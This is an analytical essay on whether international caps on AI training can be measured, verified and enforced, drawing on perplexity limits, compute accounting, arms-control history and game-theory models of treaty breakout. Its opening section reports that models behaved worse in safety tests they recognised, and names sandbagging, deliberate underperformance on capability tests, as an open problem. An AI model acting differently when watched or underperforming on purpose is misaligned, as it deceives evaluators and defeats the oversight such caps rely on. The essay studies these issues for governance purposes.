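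In a study for OpenAI, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The reason seems to be what the models thought the test was about. They succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they guessed its purpose correctly, but in only 22.8 per cent when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly, and that six models are a small sample.

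Their study concerned good conduct, while a cap on capability would require measuring skill. The more serious error in measuring skill is a score that is too low, which a model may produce by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). Harack and colleagues list sandbagging as an open problem in testing models. Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests AI systems for deception, argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings, and that without it governments may soon struggle to verify safety claims.

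In the same study, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* treats the results as a useful guide for comparing models. A cap, however, needs a score close enough to the model's true ability to settle a dispute between governments. A high score is good evidence that a model can do something, so a treaty could sensibly use one as a reason to stop the model. A low score is weak evidence that it can't, much as a clean inspection is weak evidence that a country has no hidden sites, so a treaty could not safely use one as proof of compliance. A model that nobody declared would have no score at all.

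### A score cap on the table

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November 2026 that companies agree on "common limits" based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until their ability to monitor AI reaches some concrete milestone. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a small piece of text or code, and lower is better. The published figures are log-perplexities, which average the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is customary, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37 per cent, and 0.76 means about 47 per cent.

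There is a record of what models could do at each score. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. Abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity jumped sharply below 0.80, and at about 0.76 models began to regularly solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. This record is a better basis for setting a cap than a round number of FLOP. Evaluation awareness should also distort the score less, since pre-training directly rewards lowering it.

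Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models cut text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total log loss of 80. One divides the passage into 100 tokens and scores 0.80 per token, while the other divides it into 125 and scores 0.64. A cap that forbids scores below 0.70 would allow the first model and forbid the second. Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this, but companies would still have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

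Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports other weaknesses that Pachocki himself lists. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also misses gains from later stages of development, above all from step-by-step reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Nobody knows how low the score can go, and as models approach that floor, smaller changes in score will bring larger leaps in ability. Like a cap on FLOP, a cap on perplexity could therefore fail to bind because developers could improve the parts it leaves out.

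Reuters noted that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

### How much was computed, and what

An inspector can use a developer's chips and their running time to work out how much computation the developer did, whatever program the chips ran. To find out what that computation was, the inspector has to identify the model, the data and the code.

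To check a cap on training, inspectors need to know something about what a data centre's chips computed, as well as how much. A data centre also uses its chips to answer customers' requests, and only training counts toward the cap. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit on further training of a finished model, which requires inspectors to recognize where a run began. Aguirre's count requires the history of every model that contributed. A limit on the total number of chips in a country would avoid this difficulty, but it would also limit harmless uses.

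Baker and colleagues describe a way to check whether a developer's declarations are accurate and complete. The developer declares each run and keeps records of it. Inspectors repeat parts of the computation on a small cluster that both sides have secured, and see whether the results match. They then add up the computation in all the declared runs and compare it with the data centre's total, which they estimate from sensors such as power meters. If the declared computation falls well short of the total, some computation was not declared.

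This is one of six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose. The other technical layers are security features inside the chips and devices that read the traffic between chips. The remaining three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Governments could set up these human layers fairly quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people are in on a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to circumvent the technical layers until there is substantial further research.

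The scheme also applies only to thousands of chips working for several months. It doesn't cover the lowest proposed cap, which a developer could reach with fewer chips in less time.

Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. Their scheme needs purpose-built checking hardware in data centres, which they consider feasible, and a shared data centre that every party has inspected. Five years is a long wait, because at the current rate METR reports, time horizons would double more than sixteen times in that period.

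### The price of openness

A government may refuse a check even if it works. In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered an explanation of why arms control is so rare, which an article in the national security magazine War on the Rocks applies to AI. A state will sign only if it can see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can expose the inspected state's weaknesses, which the other side could exploit in a crisis or a war. An agreement is possible only if each side can reveal enough to reassure the other without putting itself in too much danger. Otherwise there will be no treaty, even if both sides would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race.

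In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how to verify a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a ban on all tests required visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections would have given the Americans assurance, but also opportunities to spy. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert, according to the War on the Rocks article. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

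How much the difference between three and seven inspections a year mattered depended on whether the Americans feared one secret test or many. Suppose that instruments recorded 70 ambiguous tremors in a year and inspectors chose among them at random. If one tremor was a secret test, three inspections would have had a 4 per cent chance of finding it, and seven a 10 per cent chance. If ten were tests, the chances of finding at least one would have been 37 and 68 per cent. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. An AI cap would be harder to verify this way, because a single hidden training run could be enough to produce a dangerous model, whereas a state developing warheads may need a series of tests.

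Coe and Vaynman's problem is worst where outsiders can't see enough from a distance and forbidden and permitted work go on in the same building. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe illustrate this by comparing missiles with biological weapons. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use, so outsiders can count silos by satellite without learning much else. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the factory around it may contain trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of verification, partly for this reason and partly because of disputes over defence research and export controls.

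A large cluster of AI chips is a conspicuous industrial site, but the same cluster may serve customers, scientists, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector who learns enough to confirm that a training run stayed below the cap may also learn how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

Companies face a commercial version of the same trade-off. Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access to unpublished test results, training data and staff, yet METR could only estimate that Anthropic's recent progress was between 1.3 and 3 times as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful from the public report, saying it might help competitors. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that METR got more access than it had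 expected. Even with a willing company and a friendly evaluator, the public still has to take METR's word for much of the assessment. The review also took time, and if time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 60 per cent in eleven weeks.

The most promising reply is to have software check a developer's secret records and show people only the result. In the shared data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, a program could report whether a declared run followed the rules without exposing the developer's records to the other side. Cryptography already lets strangers verify one another across the internet, and Harack and colleagues think similar methods could check computation worldwide while protecting everyone's secrets. If they are right, inspectors would learn much more about compliance but little more about anything else, and a deal that Coe and Vaynman's argument rules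 out could become possible.

The War on the Rocks article is more sceptical. Even a bare series of verdicts may reveal how often a laboratory runs its experiments, and an adversary can combine it with satellite images, hiring records and electricity use. The adversary can also store the data and analyse it later with better AI. The article proposes that monitoring systems separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and let the inspected side confirm what the inspectors collected and kept. It describes as "conjecture" whether this is achievable against a determined state. Both sides would also have to trust the hardware, and each might suspect the other's suppliers.

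Privacy-preserving checks also help much more with declared runs than with undeclared ones. They let a developer prove something about a computation without revealing the computation itself. But a search for a hidden data centre may lead to a military base that has nothing to do with AI, and the government would then have to admit foreign inspectors or leave the suspicion unresolved, as in 1963.

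Chinese and American researchers have begun to work on these problems together. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the scope for cooperation on risks that cross borders. The Safe AI Forum, which promotes international dialogue on AI safety, published the paper on 24 November 2026. The researchers turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, then discuss three complementary approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They find that the available methods vary in maturity, and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research, testing and talks with public authorities and industry. They also want the two countries to develop the methods in ways that both can trust, since neither is likely to accept results from equipment that only the other understands.

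## Can a cap hold when nobody stands above the parties to enforce it?

Even if governments could detect every violation of a cap, they would still have to act on what they found. No court or police force can make the United States or China stop a training run. A cap between them would therefore have to be self-enforcing, a term people use for three different things.

### Three meanings of self-enforcing

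Physical limits hold without enforcement because nobody can break them. For example, no signal can travel faster than light, and physics limits how much computing a given amount of energy can do. But a physical limit helps only if it lies below the level of capability that people fear, and people cannot lower it if it doesn't.

Other limits are built into a device, like the speed limiter in a hire van, which the driver can't ignore but a mechanic can remove. Chips that stop computing unless their permission is renewed would be similar. A developer could not break the cap just by deciding to, but governments would still have to make sure that every factory fitted the mechanism and that nobody removed it.

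An agreement can also be self-enforcing, meaning that no party gains by breaking it. The two shops that close on Sundays have such an agreement, but it works only because they are on the same street. If they were in different towns, one could open in secret. And if one shopkeeper would stay closed on Sundays even when the other opened, the other would lose nothing by opening. Such an agreement needs no higher authority, but the parties have to check on each other and be willing to respond to violations.

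Economists who study environmental treaties use the term more narrowly, calling a treaty self-enforcing when no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing 'Self-Enforcing' International Environmental Agreements*, call this "a bit misleading" because it describes who signs a treaty, not whether they comply. For instance, countries have committed hundreds of infractions a year under the convention on trade in endangered species.

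### Why rivals race

The usual obstacle to such agreements is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at RAND, an American research organization. In the accompanying story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both keep silent than if both betray.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the game to a pause in developing the most capable AI. Two countries each choose whether to pause or advance. Survival is worth 1 to a country, and control over what comes afterwards is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one of them advances alone. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. If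 both pause, each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The table gives one country's payoff in each case.

| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| The country pauses | C = 2.5 | S = 0.6 |
| The country advances | T = 3.2 | R = 1.0 |

If the rival pauses, a country's payoff is 3.2 from advancing and 2.5 from pausing. If the rival advances, its payoff is 1.0 from advancing and 0.6 from pausing. Each country therefore advances, and both get 1.0 instead of the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

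A fine would solve the problem. If a country had to pay 1 whenever it advanced, advancing would bring 2.2 or 0, and pausing would be better in both cases. Two companies could write such a fine into a contract and have a court enforce it. Countries can't, as Barrett explains in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). An injured country can take an offender to the International Court of Justice, but the court cannot force the offender to defend itself or accept a punishment.

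The race to build AI may not be a prisoner's dilemma. In the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when it is. They model two countries that each develop AGI either at a normal pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The first to succeed receives A, and the other receives B. At equal pace, each has an even chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the gain is larger than the loss.

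Suppose being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and the slower country has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance from 50 to 70 per cent, a gain of 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If the loss is 3, they are in what economists call a coordination game. Each does best by copying the other, so they would stay careful if both were careful and keep racing if both were racing.

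Inspections are easier in a coordination game, because neither country wants to cheat and inspectors only have to reassure each side that the other is holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, they have to catch a government that gains by deceiving them. Which game the United States and China are playing depends largely on how dangerous they believe a race to be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two governments assess the risks and rewards the same way, but acknowledge that real governments may not.

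### Treaties with many members

When many countries share a problem, each can hope that the others will deal with it. Barrett's report illustrates this with ten identical countries that share a resource, such as clean air. Each country bears the whole cost of its own efforts, while all ten enjoy the benefits. Without a treaty, each country does only what is in its own interest and gets a net benefit of 3,800, compared with 20,000 if all ten cooperated fully.

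A treaty among three of the countries is stable. Each member gets 4,600, and each outsider gets 6,200, because outsiders benefit from the members' efforts without making similar ones. If a fourth country joined, it would get 5,600, less than the 6,200 it gets by staying out. The treaty therefore stops at three members and achieves only about 12 per cent of the possible gain.

The members can punish a country that leaves. With one fewer member, the others gain less from their efforts and cut them back, which hurts the country that left. The threat is credible because cutting back is in the remaining members' own interest. With many countries, though, the punishment is too small to outweigh the advantage of staying out. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion with a second model, in which the same countries interact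 repeatedly.

A cap on AI has one advantage, which is that very few countries can currently build the most capable systems. In Barrett's example, if there were only two countries, both would sign. But a cap will have to include more countries if better algorithms and cheaper chips let more of them build dangerous systems.

### How the Montreal Protocol kept countries in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, reduced what a country could gain by staying outside. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, the treaty's clause on trade, members had to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. A country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and its customers among the members. Members can exempt a non-member that reports its data and that they find fully complies with the limits, so a country could avoid the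 bans without joining.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, reports that the Montreal Protocol's threat to ban trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members was enough, and that members never had to carry it out. The threat was credible because the ban would have served the members' own interests. Without it, production of the chemicals could have moved to countries outside the treaty. Poorer countries also got easier limits at first, and by July 2007 richer countries had paid about 2.3 billion dollars into a fund to cover poorer countries' costs.

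The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases relied on countries to punish themselves. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could demand a looser cap for that period before agreeing to it, or miss the target again. A threat works better when the injured party carries it out. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. It could not make the United States remove them, but it allowed the European Union to retaliate. The EU chose products such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that mattered in the coming presidential election, and President Bush lifted the tariffs shortly before the retaliation was due to start.

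Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the Montreal Protocol had an effect, although some economists argue that it only wrote down what countries would have done anyway. Barrett concedes that the circumstances were unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, substitutes were fairly cheap, and the companies that made the old chemicals were in the best position to sell the new ones.

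An AI treaty could copy the trade clause by letting members sell advanced chips only to one another. The threat would be credible, because a member that sold chips to an outsider would be helping it pass the cap, but it would be much weaker against a country that makes its own chips. An AI company would also be worse off than the chemical manufacturers, since it would have no substitute to sell for the more capable model that the cap forbids.

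Even a trade ban that succeeds in getting countries to join a treaty does not ensure that they comply with it. McEvoy and Stranlund note that customs officers around the world often intercept illegal shipments of the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol bans. Barrett has argued that once countries have a reason to join a treaty, enforcing compliance costs nothing, because any cheating would lead the others to leave. McEvoy and Stranlund object that this works only if countries can monitor one another perfectly and for free. In their model, members have to pay an independent body to carry out random audits and fine violators.

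The cost of these audits raises the number of members a treaty needs. Suppose each country's effort costs it 3.5 and brings every country a benefit of 1. At least four countries must take part for each to come out ahead. If each must also spend 1 on enforcement, the treaty needs at least five. Two rival powers that cap their own AI can't offset the cost by adding members, so their gains from mutual restraint must cover the cost of checking.

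### The price of deterring a breakout

Gan calculates how much checking two rival countries would need and how much they would be willing to pay for. In the model, they agree to pause capability research for 36 months while safety research continues. Either could attempt a breakout, a secret advance beyond the agreed limit. The other then has a certain amount of time, the response window, to find out and act. If it discovers the breakout within that window, it resumes racing, and both countries get R, the result of an open race. If it doesn't, the cheater gets T.

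Let m be the monitoring effort, measured as the average number of findings a month that it would produce while a breakout was going on, and let w be the response window in months. The chance of discovering the breakout in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A country is better off complying if

C ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × R + e^(−mw) × T.

Solving this for m gives m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R)). The quantity ξ (xi) measures how tempting a breakout is. It is large when getting away with cheating is much better than mutual restraint.

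Monitoring costs each country η (eta) for every unit of m. A country will pay no more than it gains from the agreement, which is C − R, so m can't exceed (C − R)/η. Cooperation is therefore possible if

ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/η.

If the two countries differ, each has its own monitoring requirement and spending limit, and the cap can hold only if the higher requirement does not exceed the lower limit.

With the numbers from the table, ξ is ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. Gan sets the window at the start of the pause to 12 months and η to 27. The countries need 0.383/12 = 0.032 findings a month and can tolerate up to 1.5/27 = 0.056, so the agreement is possible.

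This is very little monitoring. At 0.032 findings a month, a breakout would take 31 months on average to discover. The chance of discovering it within the window is 32 per cent, so it would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cheating still gains nothing on average because a failed attempt loses so much. A cheater would get 1.0 about a third of the time and 3.2 about two-thirds of the time, which averages 2.5, the same as complying.

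Such odds would deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but they give little protection against one that misjudges them or likes to gamble. Gan's condition makes a breakout unprofitable, but not necessarily unlikely to succeed. If the countries spent the most they were willing to, a breakout would still succeed about 51 per cent of the time. Cutting its chances to 10 per cent would take 0.19 findings a month, about three and a half times the rate they would pay for.

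The threat to resume racing must also be credible. It is credible with Gan's numbers, because a country that has caught its rival cheating gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by continuing to wait. But if a race is dangerous enough, the injured country would rather tolerate the breakout. Gan models AI development on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. With the risks from that scenario in place of the milder ones above, the leading country's threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement is possible only from then until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little by cooperating that the agreement is hardly possible.

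### Why time runs out

The response window shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply. In Gan's example, one country starts six months ahead. If that country paused alone, the other would need 12 months to catch up, because most of the follower's progress comes from learning what the leader has already discovered, and less remains to be learned as the gap closes. But the pause stops only capability research, while both countries' computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore makes the same progress in less time.

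| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Findings a month affordable | Agreement possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.056 | yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 0.056 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.056 | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.056 | yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.056 | no |

The window shrinks to 0.383/0.0556 = 6.9 months at month 18.9. At that point, the countries need as much monitoring as the agreement can justify. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but its burden would outweigh the agreement's benefits. The AI Futures Project's own plan has the United States and China pause for five years, so with these numbers the agreement would end less than a third of the way through.

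Gan also varies the assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month at which the agreement is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the period the model covers |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never possible |
| A country needs one month to restart its programme | 14.8 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
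| Both countries do the same safety research, with verification | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never possible |

Halving the cost of monitoring cuts the necessary window to about 3.4 months, and the agreement is then possible until month 31.8. After that, a breakout would take longer than the time left in the 36-month pause, so the scheduled restart would come first. The model no longer applies from that point, but the agreement has not failed.

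The last row matters most for the United States and China if the gap between them narrows. A follower with equal computing power needs 4.4 months to close a six-month lead, because it relies on its own research rather than copying. Such countries could not begin an agreement at the original monitoring cost, but they could at half that cost.

In the model, the window shrinks only because computing power grows. A pause that also froze each country's stock of chips would keep the window open, which is a strong argument for limiting hardware as well as research. Each government would still need to know how many chips the other had.

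The dates are illustrative. Gan chose the values for survival, control and the cost of monitoring, and says that no evidence guides the first two. The model leaves out false alarms and the military secrets that inspections can expose. It also assumes that passing the leader's frozen level is decisive in itself. In the same scenario, a follower that broke out at the start of the pause would overtake the waiting leader, but the leader would restart and still reach the final stage of development first. If only that final stage matters, the follower gains much less by cheating. Even where the agreement is possible, mutual racing remains a stable outcome, so the two countries could still fail to agree.

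### When the prize is near

The RAND studies find another reason for deterrence to weaken, which would apply even if computing power stopped growing. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the two countries choose their pace repeatedly until one develops AGI, with both benefiting from ordinary progress in the meantime. If one country accelerates, the other responds by accelerating permanently. This threat deters acceleration only while enough rounds are likely to remain.

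In the earlier example with a catastrophe cost of 1, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country gains 1 a round from ordinary progress when both are careful, 0.5 when both race, and 1.5 when it accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any round, keeping the agreement is worth 15 and breaking it is worth 10.6. If the chance is 90 per cent, keeping it is worth 6.1 and breaking it is worth 6.6. The punishment is the same in both cases, but in the second AGI would probably arrive before the punishment took effect.

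Sytsma and Moon, in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), drop the assumption that each country can see what the other has done. In the first stage of their model, each government decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. In the second, the two governments repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret, until AGI arrives. A government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that it is complying, so domestic oversight comes before any international agreement. Whether restraint is possible depends on the country with more to lose from openness, so Sytsma and Moon suggest that a country might help its rival build oversight.

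Their results also suggest that fear may not restrain every government. A government that expects to suffer from a catastrophe of its own making has some reason not to cheat, but this does not stop a government that cheats in order to reach AGI first. Only the prospect of detection deters that government, and it deters less as AGI approaches. Sytsma and Moon therefore recommend that governments make a country's position after AGI depend on how it behaved before, through arrangements set up while ordinary punishments still work. However, a country that had cheated its way to AGI might by then be too powerful for anyone to penalize.

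The proposed oversight includes registers of computing power, licences, facility audits and incident reports. The teams and auditors that companies have promised under the White House accord would provide a little of this, but only voluntarily and only at six companies.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In Gan's model, a country that catches its rival cheating starts racing again. A harsher response that left the cheater with a payoff of 0 instead of 1.0 would lower ξ to ln(3.2/2.5) = 0.247, and deterrence would need about a third less monitoring.

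In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for one such response, disabling the rival's project. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower could attack without being destroyed itself. A state that tried to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage it, preferably through cyberattacks rather than physical force. The threat sets a cap of sorts without a treaty, since no state could push its systems past the point at which the others would act.

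Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect this standoff to stay stable on its own. They note that the superpowers had to work to maintain nuclear deterrence, for example with the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. For sabotage to deter, each side must know that the other is ready to carry it out, and must be able to tell a limited act of sabotage from the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep large stocks of AI chips away from rogue regimes and extremists, whom such threats might not deter. They suggest adding verification and off-switches that several states control jointly, which would bring the scheme close to an ordinary arms control agreement.

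*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists what such a threat requires. States need clear red lines that they can monitor, and the ability and will to act when a rival crosses one. Security at AI projects must be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival states to see what is going on and interfere. Large training runs might be fairly easy to sabotage, but it is unclear whether sabotage would work repeatedly against the same country. Governments may also be too slow to develop the means.

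Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, raise further objections to relying on threats of sabotage. Such a threat works only if important decision-makers already believe it, and there is always a risk that somebody has not understood it. The resulting attack could escalate, in the worst case to nuclear war. The arrangement would probably be temporary too, because better hardware and algorithms will keep changing what a state needs for a dangerous project. It may also make AI systems less safe, because states that have to police their rivals and remain competitive would want AI that strongly favours its owner, which could make it more likely to seek power. They acknowledge that the risk of escalation also rises in an unrestrained race, so sabotage may still be the lesser danger.

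A state that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its data centres or put them underground, which would make any agreed limit harder to verify. The threat of sabotage can therefore support a cap only if states believe that declared projects within the limit are safe from attack.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, suggests that rivals may end up sabotaging each other without intending it as a way to keep the peace. In a single round of Root's game between the United States and China, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. A shared existential threat could make cooperation possible.

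Others would rather reduce the reward for breaking out. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the danger comes from the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want states to become more resilient, which they expect would deter conflict as it did between the nuclear powers in the Cold War. In Gan's terms, resilience would lower T, the reward for a successful breakout. If T were 2.8 instead of 3.2 and nothing else changed, ξ would fall from 0.38 to 0.18, and the two countries would need less than half as much monitoring.

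## How far, and for how long, does a limit on computation hold capability down?

How soon better algorithms undermine a cap on computation depends on whether the cap limits the total computation in a training run, the rate at which a system computes, or the share of a company's computation used to make models more capable.

### What less computation costs a model

A cap on total training computation can hold capability down only if models trained with less computation are less capable. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tested this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms and data, so computation accounts for most of the difference in ability. Plotted on logarithmic scales, METR's time horizon rose with training computation in roughly straight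 lines over about four orders of magnitude. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the computation gave a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

At that slope, cutting the largest run from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP would shorten a model's time horizon about eightfold, for example from 16 hours to two. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only two model families and Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from other tests. The lines also flatten somewhat at the top.

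Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, he repeatedly said the shortage was what was holding China back.

### From 3 to 60 times a year

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early proposal to give one international body the exclusive right to build advanced AI, called a cap on computation effective "in the short-term", until better algorithms forced an adjustment. Estimates of how quickly algorithms improve range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction each year in the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026).

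The figure of 3, which covers pre-training only, comes from a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, 2025) by Aaron Scher, who is also lead author on the draft treaty with the 10^24 cap.

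Scher estimated how fast the training computation needed to reach a given capability fell, using models from 2023 to 2025. For each score on a combined index of capability, he took the models that had reached it with less training computation than any before them and fitted a line to their computation over time. The median fall across scores was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement of which scores mattered was 60-fold. He expected a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

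Part of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from what Scher included. His figures cover the later stages of training, which have improved a great deal since 2023. They also measure catch-up, meaning how little computation it takes to reach a level that somebody else has already reached.

If a cap of 10^24 FLOP takes effect, algorithms must become 100 times as efficient before a permitted run can match what once took 10^26 FLOP. If their efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, that takes ln 100 ÷ ln g years.

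| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Years until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho's 2024 study, models from 2012 to 2023 | 4.2 |
| 10 | Ho's best guess in 2026 | 2.0 |
| 16 | Scher's median | 1.7 |
| 60 | Scher's weighted average | 1.1 |

Governments could instead keep lowering the cap to hold capability where it was. After the same number of years, the cap would be 10^22 FLOP, which a single H100 at one-third utilization performs in about a year. Barnett expects that governing AI through computation will eventually stop working if algorithms keep improving, for instance when one consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

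All these estimates are uncertain, especially the high ones. Ho reviewed them in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Fitting a trend to a handful of models can give absurd results, in one case growth of 30,000 times a year, and companies often don't publish how much computation they used. Some also tune their models to the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. Ho's 2024 study, which used the statistical approach, assumed that every company had equally good algorithms at any given time. One critic calculated that without this assumption the growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho's best guess is now 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, and he says it might change from day to day.

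Other methods mostly give estimates at the lower end. Whitfill and colleagues inferred a rate of 3.5 times a year from METR's time horizons, with a 95 per cent interval from about 2 to 37. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale and got results higher than the 2024 study's but broadly consistent with them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about 6 times a year for modern models.

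*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post whose author admits to having no experience of training language models, argues for a much slower rate. It compares GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train. That is a 600-fold saving in seven years. The post's guess is that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, tuning to the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations, which is what a cap in FLOP limits. Together they give a factor of 40, or 1.7 times a year, and at that rate a cap would take almost nine years to loosen a hundredfold. GPT-2 is very weak by today's standards, however, and the rate may be different for stronger models.

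### Copying from a stronger model

Developers can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it copied and used 3 per cent of the training computation. If a cap counted only the final training run, a developer could use distillation to make up immediately for a cut in computation of about thirtyfold.

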